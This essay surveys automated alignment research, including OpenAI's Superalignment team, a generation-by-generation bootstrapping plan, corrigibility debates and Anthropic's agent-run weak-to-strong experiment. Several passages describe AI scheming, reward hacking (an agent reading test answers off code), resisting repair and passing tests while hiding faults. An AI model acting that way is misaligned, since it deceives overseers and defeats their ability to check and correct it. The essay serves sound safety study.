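# Relying on More Powerful AI to Solve the Problems of Powerful AI

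## The proposal and the reasons for it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems do what people want. A common plan is for researchers to use current AI systems to work out how to make future ones safe, to check what other AI systems produce, and to protect society against the harm that AI makes possible.

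The reasoning behind these plans is that powerful AI creates a problem that people are too slow, or too few, to solve in time, so a more powerful AI should help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this "a leading proposal" for making AI safe. Most of the paper is about how the proposal could fail.

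Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Someone who asks an assistant to clear out an inbox wants the junk deleted and the letter from the bank kept. An assistant that deletes everything has followed the instruction but not the user's intent, and a faster assistant with the same misunderstanding would do the damage sooner. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or when it faces a situation its training didn't cover. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

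AI could help in three ways. It could do safety research by proposing experiments, writing the code, running them and analysing the results. It could help people judge other AI, for instance by pointing out a flaw in a long answer that a human reader would have missed. Or it could defend society by finding security holes before attackers do or by countering misinformation. These jobs are different enough that success at one wouldn't guarantee success at the others. For example, what a safety experiment showed is harder to settle than whether a security hole exists, and competent researchers can disagree about it for years.

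### From Good to Superalignment

The idea is much older than the technology. In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

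People who quote the passage usually drop that condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition matters because it shows that Good assumed people would have to ask the machine how to control it. In a 1962 chapter he had already suggested that intelligent machines would need to give political and economic advice "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence", such as unemployment caused by robots.

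Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He didn't say that the machines would be unable to find the answer.

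The modern version comes from Jan Leike, who in 2022 was working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike borrowed the start-up term "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He argued that people might not be able to work out a complete solution to alignment, so they should pursue the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

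Such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel, and people could then pick the best of a hundred or a million ideas. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew as long as some of what it shared was useful. Leike acknowledged that experimental alignment research looks a lot like ordinary AI research, so a system that is good at one will probably be good at the other, and might speed up AI progress more than safety. He argued that AI research was heading for automation anyway. That may be right, but it only shows that the plan wouldn't make the situation much worse, not that safety research would outpace AI progress.

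OpenAI turned the idea into a company programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist at the time. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI's reason was that the usual training methods rely on people rating an AI's output, and people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". To align the first automated researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. It also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose, to check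 whether its tests would detect them.

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and giving them other work. Kahn's sources also said that the team never received the promised computing power. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said the work would now be more deeply integrated with its other research, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

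None of this refutes Leike's proposal, because the team never built an automated alignment researcher. It did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, and other researchers have since built on them. But the episode is a reason to be careful about plans that depend on a company's future generosity towards safety work.

### What the companies plan now

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, he says that people still wrote most of the research code by hand at the beginning of 2025. By the end of the year, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of it and doing most of the work of reading transcripts and searching other models for signs of misalignment. Leike now expects the automated alignment researcher to come from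 a series of small improvements to existing models, which would let safeguards improve in small steps too.

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research was becoming more important as AI began to build itself, because safety research would otherwise fall behind. It added that once Claude is better at this research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

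OpenAI holds a similar view, two years after it closed the Superalignment team. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) supports automating research partly because doing so "could help us solve alignment and build defenses against increasingly capable AI". OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. In the same post, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research.

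Google DeepMind instead emphasises AI that helps people judge AI. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how part of its safety and alignment team, under the name "Amplified Oversight", is looking for ways a weak overseer can give a strong AI system good incentives during training. Ideally, this would be enough to align AI that surpasses people. The team is also preparing for the possibility that Google's own Gemini models will soon drive AI research directly. The company has been less enthusiastic about automated alignment research. According to The Decoder, it sees automation as a supporting tool and contrasts its strategy with OpenAI's, which puts automation at the centre.

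### How AI work can go wrong, and which work is hard to check

Reward hacking is the milder of two kinds of misbehaviour that come up constantly in this field. It means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for keeping calls short, some will hang up on customers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an AI agent running an experiment in which a model had to predict whether pieces of code were correct. The agent found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answers. Anthropic's researchers noticed and disqualified the result.

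Scheming, which is worse, means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A bookkeeper who steals from the firm and keeps a clean set of books for the auditor is scheming, but one who rounds a few figures to get home early is not. Bowkis and colleagues use a similar definition, under which an AI agent can occasionally hack a reward without being a schemer. The difference matters when using AI for safety research because a careless agent makes mistakes wherever the work is hard, whereas a scheming one can put them where it expects nobody to look.

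The other distinction is between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as adding up a restaurant bill or proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and competent people may disagree about the result, as they do when judging which of two job applications is better written or deciding what a research paper implies.

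Fuzzy tasks aren't always hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of spotting a bus in a picture. It is surprisingly difficult to define a bus, but anyone can see at a glance whether the answer is right. The problem is with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Adding more judges doesn't remove systematic errors. If interviewers made random mistakes about job candidates, most of the mistakes would cancel out in a panel of five. But if all five are charmed by the same confident manner, they will agree on the wrong person and feel very sure about it.

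Whole scientific fields have made mistakes like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium, the aether, for which they had no good evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing. Alignment researchers are in a worse position, as Bowkis and colleagues explain. To make an AI more capable, researchers can train it, measure it on a benchmark and try again. But they can't release a powerful AI and wait to see whether it does serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then decide how much they can infer from a good result. That decision is fuzzy and may well be hard to supervise.

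### The case for the proposal and the basic objection

One strong reason to use AI for this research is that human researchers are scarce. Leike complained in 2022 that the field had far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Hiring is slow, and the Superalignment team had about 25 people at the end, even though OpenAI had said the problem it was working on could lead to human extinction. If AI can do the work, a company can turn money and computing power directly into research. OpenAI says its research organisation was already using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. That figure measures how long the agents ran and is only weak evidence of how good their work was. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in at least once.

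The other strong reason is that time may be short. Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with jumps in the next few years at least as large as those of the last three years. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reprints a 2026 statement, signed by senior figures at the leading laboratories, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, safety research will have to keep up with AI research done at machine speed, and it is hard to see how it could do that without using AI too. Some very basic knowledge is also missing, such as a satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply what they learned in training to new situations. Pachocki doubts that anyone will find such a theory soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

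The argument from short time is the weaker of the two, because the companies that make it also set the pace of AI development. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Good had much the same worry in 1998. The statement that Clark reprints asks the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. If that effort succeeded, it would weaken the argument from short time more than the argument from scarce researchers, since a few extra years don't help much with a problem that people can't solve at all.

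A basic objection is that if a problem is too hard for people to solve, they might not be able to recognise a solution. The plan in OpenAI's Superalignment announcement faces this objection. OpenAI wanted an automated researcher because people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, but somebody would still have to decide whether the researcher's answers were good.

Leike replied that checking is often easier than producing. A sudoku that takes an hour to fill in takes a minute to check. He added that if people can't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI to help them, then they can't rely on proposals from human researchers either. This is a fair point, though a human researcher hasn't gone through training that rewards whatever reviewers approve of. Supporters also answer that each generation of AI would only have to help align the next, slightly stronger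 one, so nobody would have to go straight to judging a superintelligence.

How much the objection matters depends on the task. It matters little when the work can be clearly checked, as with a proof that no one could have found but people can still check line by line. It matters a lot when human judgement errs in a consistent direction, because a wrong answer can then look right to every reviewer, and adding reviewers won't help. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important steps in alignment research are prone to this kind of error. For its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are nowhere near as neat.

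## How each AI generation is meant to make the next one safe

Drawing on earlier proposals by Leike and others, Bowkis and colleagues present a simple model of how each AI generation could help align the next, slightly stronger one. They treat AI development as a numbered series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N is the generation in use now, and Agent N+1 is the one the developer wants to release next.

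Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. They combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment (OSA), an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the research on Agent N+2. People hand over a larger share of the research with each generation. Relying on one generation of AI to do the safety work that the next one needs is usually called bootstrapping.

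An OSA might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement, but it has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Forecasters can build up that record over hundreds of days, but an AI developer will release only a handful of generations, and one bad release could be catastrophic. Nobody can check an OSA by counting hits and misses, so people have to trust the reasoning behind it.

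### Who does the work

Bowkis and colleagues picture early stages in which people set the research directions and put the OSA together. Agents do fairly open-ended jobs within those directions, such as raising a score on an alignment test, building test environments or watching other models for bad behaviour. The OSA might consist mostly of experiments in which the new model behaved well in many different situations, plus some evidence from inside the model. People judge whether the good behaviour would carry over to untested situations, and whether the model has only learned to do well on the tests.

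Even then, agents make a lot of small decisions. An agent looking for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret what the model does. These choices shape the results that people then use to draw their conclusions.

Later on, agents propose new lines of research and decide how to measure success. They also write more and more of the OSA, which may look like a human one at first but gradually fill up with concepts that people don't know. People still review the results and allocate resources, as a research funder would. This makes it hard for them to catch errors, just as a grant officer can easily tell whether a final report is on time and on topic but will rarely find a mistake in its statistics.

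There may be no clear moment when one stage ends and the other begins. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer (2025) imagines a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, about as much as 5,000 people could do in an eight-hour shift. The researcher may still have to click "approve" before each deployment, but wouldn't know if the agents were making up their safety results. Clymer would say that the handover to AI has already happened, despite the human sign-off.

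### The plan as an induction

The bootstrapping plan has the same structure as induction, a method mathematicians use to prove that a statement is true of every number in a series. They first prove the base case, which is that the statement is true of the first number. Then they prove the step, which is that if the statement is true of any one number, it is also true of the next. In the plan, the base case is that Agent 0, the first in the chain, is not scheming. The step is that Agent N, working with people, can make Agent N+1 safe and show that it is safe.

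Agent 0 is the base case of the induction, so developers have to establish by other means that it is trustworthy. If they get this wrong, Agent 0 could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and the damage would carry over to later agents.

The step can fail in two ways even if Agent 0 is honest. The researchers and Agent N might fail to align Agent N+1 and know it, which would be disappointing but not dangerous, as long as the developer then stops. Or they might produce a convincing OSA with a serious mistake in it, and the developer would release a misaligned system in good faith. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about the undetected mistake.

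A footnote adds a requirement that the whole chain depends on. Suppose that Agent 5 has no hidden goals, but its research is so intricate that nobody can tell its good papers from its bad ones. Agent 5 might be safe to use for many jobs, but it would be useless for assessing Agent 6, because nobody could turn its findings into a reliable estimate. So the OSA for Agent 5 has to cover both whether Agent 5 is scheming and whether people can judge its research well enough to assess Agent 6.

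This makes the step harder to achieve. The statement that must now hold throughout the chain is "Agent N is not scheming, and people can judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+1." The second condition will probably get harder to meet over time, since more capable agents can design more elaborate experiments.

The comparison with mathematical induction also makes the plan look more reliable than it is. A mathematician uses one proof to cover the step from each number to the next. But getting from Agent 2 to Agent 3 is a different research problem from getting from Agent 7 to Agent 8, and success with the first is only modest evidence about the second.

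### What a chain does to the odds

Since nobody can prove the step, each one has only some probability of succeeding. Write p₀ for the probability that Agent 0 is not scheming, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability that each step succeeds given that everything before it did. The probability that the whole chain of n steps holds is then

p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If Agent 0 is certainly trustworthy and each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole chain holds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, the result is about 0.60 after ten steps and below 0.50 after fourteen. To be 99 percent sure of all ten steps, a developer would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each. If there is only a 90 percent chance that Agent 0 is trustworthy, the 0.90 in the first example falls to about 0.81.

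Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up. Some failures are harmless because the developer realises that it has no solution and stops. How much of the remaining 10 or 40 percent is harmless depends on how good people are at noticing that they have failed.

The arithmetic also shows that small steps are safer than one big step only if the risk of each is low enough. Suppose that going straight to the final system would carry a 20 percent risk of failure, and that a developer splits the jump into ten steps. If each step carries a 1 percent risk, the total falls to about 10 percent. But if each carries a 3 percent risk, perhaps because the developer rushes the tests for each release, the total rises to about 26 percent. The break-even point is about 2.2 percent per step. It is reasonable to expect small steps to carry less risk than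 that, because a slightly stronger agent should have fewer ways to surprise the people and agents testing it. But this is an assumption, which developers could test on weaker models.

### Do errors have to accumulate?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that nothing that goes wrong is later fixed. In *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) argues that a sufficiently cooperative AI would help fix it. He uses "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing and lets them correct their mistakes.

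An AI that designs another AI would normally give it its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what people want, the new AI inherits the distortion, which may get worse. A corrigible AI would instead want its successor to have the preferences of the people overseeing it. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it can work out that its overseers would want it to understand them better. Similarly, a new secretary who has misunderstood the office's filing system but wants to follow it will ask about odd cases and welcome corrections, and will probably train the next secretary better as a result.

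Christiano concludes that developers only have to get close enough. Christiano compares the series of AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than someone crossing a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. Getting close enough may not be very hard, because an AI doesn't need a deep theory of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. Such predictions should also get better as AI gets smarter.

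If Christiano is right, the odds are better. Suppose again that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault, but that a faulty generation has a 50 percent chance of producing a sound successor. After ten steps, the chance that the current generation is sound is about 91 percent rather than 60 percent, and it stays there however long the chain gets. If the chance of repair is only 10 percent, the figure after ten steps is about 73 percent.

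This calculation assumes that a fault does no irreversible harm before somebody repairs it and that the faulty agent doesn't resist the repair. If the fault is scheming, the agent has a reason to resist, and the chance of repair could be close to zero.

Christiano acknowledges that an AI that cooperates only because it happens to share its overseers' long-term goals could become their adversary over a slight difference in those goals. An AI that learns to cooperate in training might also fail to do so in unfamiliar conditions, and Christiano doesn't think learned corrigibility is enough protection against this. He also discusses a related worry from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weak might behave in extreme ways once it is smart enough to reconsider the principle behind its behaviour. Christiano replies that corrigibility would be part of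 how the AI reasons rather than a principle it would re-examine, though nobody knows whether future systems will work like that.

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) makes a more detailed objection, using the analogy of a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They would soon fix the leaks, and the ship would pass every test they could run. But the customer wants to know whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and more lake tests can't settle that. The builders need to understand how a storm differs from a lake and strengthen the ship accordingly.

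An AI faces its hardest conditions after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects developers to fix the faults they can see quickly, then find nothing more to work on while the most important faults remain. The usual way to fix an AI makes this worse. Developers train it against examples of the bad behaviour until the behaviour stops, and they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

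A cooperative AI might not be much help, because it may not know about its own faults either. People sometimes don't discover that they want something until it comes within reach, and the same could be true of an AI that has never had much power.

The generation-by-generation plan is meant to expose AI to new conditions gradually, so that developers can fix problems at each step. Gillen considers a version in which developers keep testing and training the AI throughout the change in conditions, and doubts that it helps much. An AI that is already a better researcher than any person, and that discovers it would rather not be corrected, could probably recognise a test and pass it.

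Gillen's conclusion that this route is nearly certain to fail seems too strong. It rests on imagining faults that hypothetical AI designs could hide, and Gillen admits that a creative person can think up too many of them. But the weaker point, that the easy faults are fixed first, is hard to dispute. It suggests that the chance of repair will fall with each generation. A 50 percent chance might be about right for the crude faults of early agents but far too high for the subtle ones that remain later.

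### Trust passed down the line

Clymer is also optimistic about self-correction, and compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small nudge the ball rolls back to the middle, and only a hard one knocks it out. If each generation is a small change from the last, the agents should have time to find and fix whatever the change broke. Clymer says nobody knows whether the comparison holds in practice.

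Yudkowsky and others challenged this in the comments on Clymer's post. Clymer gave the example of an AI that could faithfully simulate a top researcher working for three months. It would help build one that simulates six months of the researcher's work, which would help build one that simulates a year, and so on. Ten doublings would turn three months into 256 years. Clymer agreed that errors could compound, but argued that faithful simulations would watch for them, and that a varied population of simulations would fail in different ways and could catch each other's faults.

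Yudkowsky compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison after changing "control" to "create". People at the start of the chain couldn't stop the systems at the end from disobeying. They would have to trust those systems on the grounds that each generation had good reason to trust the next.

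That is a big concession, because control can be tested directly on the last AI in the chain, by trying to make it misbehave and seeing whether the safeguards hold. Trust passed down the chain depends on every earlier judgement having been right. Another commenter added that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. A third said the central difficulty was being left out, namely that after training an AI to stop scheming, you mostly can't tell whether you have stopped the scheming or just lost the ability to detect it. Clymer agreed that this would take careful and rather paranoid work, but thought researchers could make progress by experiment.

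### Conditions for a safe handover

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) starts from Leike's "minimal viable product", which Carlsmith takes to mean AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still review this AI's work as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem. Reaching this point therefore doesn't require a full handover, in which people no longer do anything useful to keep the research safe or sound.

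Carlsmith sets three conditions for getting there:

- **Evaluation:** people can judge the AI's research well enough, including the parts that no experiment or formal proof can check.
- **Scheming:** the AI is not scheming against the research, or people can get safe, expert-level work out of it even if it is.
- **Resources:** developers put in enough time, data, computing power and staff.

The condition on scheming could be met in several ways. The first AI systems good enough for the job might not be schemers at all, which Carlsmith finds plausible if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they would be schemers by default, developers might manage to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could use an AI they suspect of scheming, accept only work they can check very thoroughly, and block its other opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening.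 Developers should use it only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

Carlsmith also addresses a circularity. If building the first automated expert took a large amount of expert research that people couldn't do themselves, they would need help from another source, because the automated expert wouldn't exist yet. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it would mostly take experimental work of the kind that researchers already do and that weaker AI can already help with. If so, the chain can get started. If it takes a deep theoretical advance first, people may have to make that advance without much help.

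Clymer instead asks whether handing over to AI agents is safer than keeping people in charge. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of false alarms, so a handover might reduce the risk even if much of it remains. Clymer thinks it would if the agents meet two conditions.

The capability condition is that the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the job requires. A developer could test this by working with them for months and trying hard to make them fail. It could also leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of their training data and see whether they rediscover the results. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, and will stay at least as safe as people until the job is done.

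Clymer expects trust to be much harder to establish than capability. The best support for it would be good evidence that the agents are not faking their good behaviour, and tests that resemble the real job. Clymer would also have AI agents run safeguards on each other and give them incentives, such as rewards for reporting another agent's misbehaviour, but regards these measures as backup. Trust also depends on the agents not all going wrong in the same way, since if one copy of a model accepts a bad idea, all of them may.

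Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly above the minimum capability needed. This fits the plan of having each generation make the next one safe, because a weaker AI is easier to assess and can then assess stronger ones.

Clymer compares a handover with continued human oversight of the same work, but leaves out the option of not building the next generation yet. Agents could be safer than tired human overseers and still not be safe enough to put in charge of building much more powerful AI.

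### An untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty

Critics of bootstrapping can object to the plan without identifying a step that would fail. A company that adopts it is admitting that it doesn't expect its own researchers to solve alignment in the time available, and it doesn't know how hard the problem is. It intends to use a method that nobody has ever tried, and failure could end humanity. Because people tend to underestimate problems they don't understand and overestimate methods they haven't tried, these critics argue that no one should begin such a project without a very good reason, even if each step looks sensible.

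Supporters can answer that developers will be able to practise the method on the early agents, which are weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. They can drop what fails and measure how often their assessments were wrong. This is a real advantage over a plan that has to work the first time on a superintelligence. But Gillen's objection still applies, because a good record with Agents 1 to 4 would show only that the method works on agents whose research people can still judge.

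Others would say that the plan is risky but the alternatives are worse, because a less careful company will build the same thing if this one stops. That may be true, but it is no reason to think the method will work. A company that believed this argument should be open about the danger and push for an agreement that would let everyone slow down. The 2026 statement that Clark reprints is a step in that direction.

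Carlsmith largely agrees about slowing down, and thinks that frantically doing a lot of automated safety research during very rapid AI progress would be extremely dangerous, even if the research went well. But Carlsmith doesn't want to count on a long global pause, or on the problem turning out to be easy, and so thinks people should try very hard to make automated alignment research work.

The two positions have something in common, because the plan itself needs a way to stop. An OSA is useful only if an unfavorable one can block the release of Agent N+1. A developer that expects a competitor to release something similar within weeks will be under great pressure to treat an uncertain assessment as a favorable one.

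## AI agents researching how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model

The bootstrapping plan needs supervisors who can train AI that is more capable than they are. Nobody can test this yet on AI much smarter than people, but researchers can test a small version by having a weak existing model supervise a stronger one. In 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The agents did far better than two of Anthropic's human researchers, at least on the score both groups were trying to raise.

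### Weak-to-strong supervision

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), while working on OpenAI's Superalignment project. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. That copy's score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

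They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student gets 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would score 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0. PGR doesn't show how big the gap was. A student that went from 60 to 61.5 percent under a ceiling of 62 percent would also score 0.75.

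A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from its original training, and the teacher's labels only have to show it what the task is. In the same way, a native Spanish speaker can usually tell what the phrases in a badly misprinted Spanish phrase book should say. But the training also rewards the student for copying the teacher's errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise at first and then fall as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

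Their results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which is several years older. The share rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's.

On chess puzzles the student recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, so the researchers tried bootstrapping, in which each model taught a slightly larger one, from the smallest up to the largest. This worked better than having the smallest teach the largest directly, which is encouraging for the plan of aligning AI in small steps. But bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer).

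Ordinary training generally did worst on reward modelling, where it recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. This is worrying because companies use reward models to align their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman AI without further work.

Improving on these results was hard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried weak-to-strong supervision with small public models and found that the student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. It then tried several changes to the training, including removing suspicious labels and having the student relabel its own data, but none helped consistently. Only the reward for confidence showed signs of working, and the evidence was weak.

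### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the problem. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both public models from Alibaba. The student is about eight times the size of the teacher, but both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours.

The researchers prepared three datasets of questions with two possible answers. The model has to choose the better of two replies in the chat dataset, label solutions as correct or incorrect in the mathematics dataset, and do the same for programs in the coding dataset. Each dataset had one test with similar examples and another with different or harder ones. The agents developed their methods on the chat data, and the researchers held back the mathematics and coding data to see whether the methods would work on other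 tasks.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, along with code for training models and for the older methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. The human researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so to find out how good a method was, an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

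Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat data. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a total of 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, so it doesn't show that an agent gets more out of each experiment than a person does. The humans were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the humans' baselines to start from. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would also put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Still, the result shows that a team of agents can run many experiments, learn from them and make real progress for less than $20,000, which is most of what Anthropic was hoping for.

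### How one of the methods works

The agents came up with a wide range of methods. One of the simplest reached 0.68. It trains the student on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them. A much more elaborate method, which looks inside the student for a pattern that tracks the truth, reached 0.93.

The EM posterior method, which scored 0.78, is a good one to follow in detail because Anthropic later tried it on one of its own models. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden facts and improving the model used to guess them. Here the hidden facts are the correct labels. The method tries to estimate when the teacher is wrong:

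1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two replies, A or B, is better. Ask in several different wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it leans each time.
2. For each pair of replies, collect four clues: how confident the teacher was, which way the strong model leans on average, how much its answers vary with the wording, and whether it agrees with the teacher.
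3. Use these clues to estimate how reliable the teacher is on each pair. This takes two numbers, the chance *t* that the teacher picks A when A really is better, and the chance *f* that it picks A when B is better. The method chooses the estimates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave, without seeing any correct answers.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's opinion. If the strong model gives A a probability *p* of being better and the teacher picks A, the new probability is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).
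5. Train the student on these corrected probabilities. Its predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so use them to repeat the estimates and the training, twice in all.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 30 percent chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. If the teacher is reliable on pairs like this one, with *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, the probability rises to about 66 percent, so A becomes the more likely choice. If the teacher is barely better than a coin flip, with *t* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.5, the probability rises only to about 34 percent, so the label has little effect.

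The formula also shows that the method can catch the teacher's mistakes only where the strong model doesn't share them. If the strong model wrongly gives A an 80 percent chance and a seemingly reliable teacher makes the same mistake, the probability of A goes up to about 95 percent. Shared mistakes could be a serious problem if the teachers are people and the strong model learned most of what it knows from human writing.

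Wen and colleagues could still follow what the agents had done, and say that checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. But they describe some of the methods as alien, such as one that picks training examples partly by whether similar examples have the same label. They expect methods to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

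### Why different starting points helped

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, which was short and deliberately vague. One example, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", meaning ways of drawing out what a model knows without labels. Another nine agents, given no directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

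To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven types, then used Shannon entropy to measure how varied the team's work was at each moment. Entropy is zero if all nine agents are trying the same type of idea and about 3.2 bits if each is trying a different one. Agents given directions kept working on a variety of types, while those without directions soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

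This makes sense because the agents were copies of one model and would tend to find the same ideas promising. Starting them in different places lets them find a good idea sooner. *Athanor* (2026) reports something similar in another project, where four agents trained the same Qwen3-4B-Base model into a general assistant. They matched the developer's own version for about $12,000, but also settled early on a single recipe.

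Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, agents rushed into full experiments without first checking the assumptions behind them, which they had done with a small test when left alone. Agents also did poorly when given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

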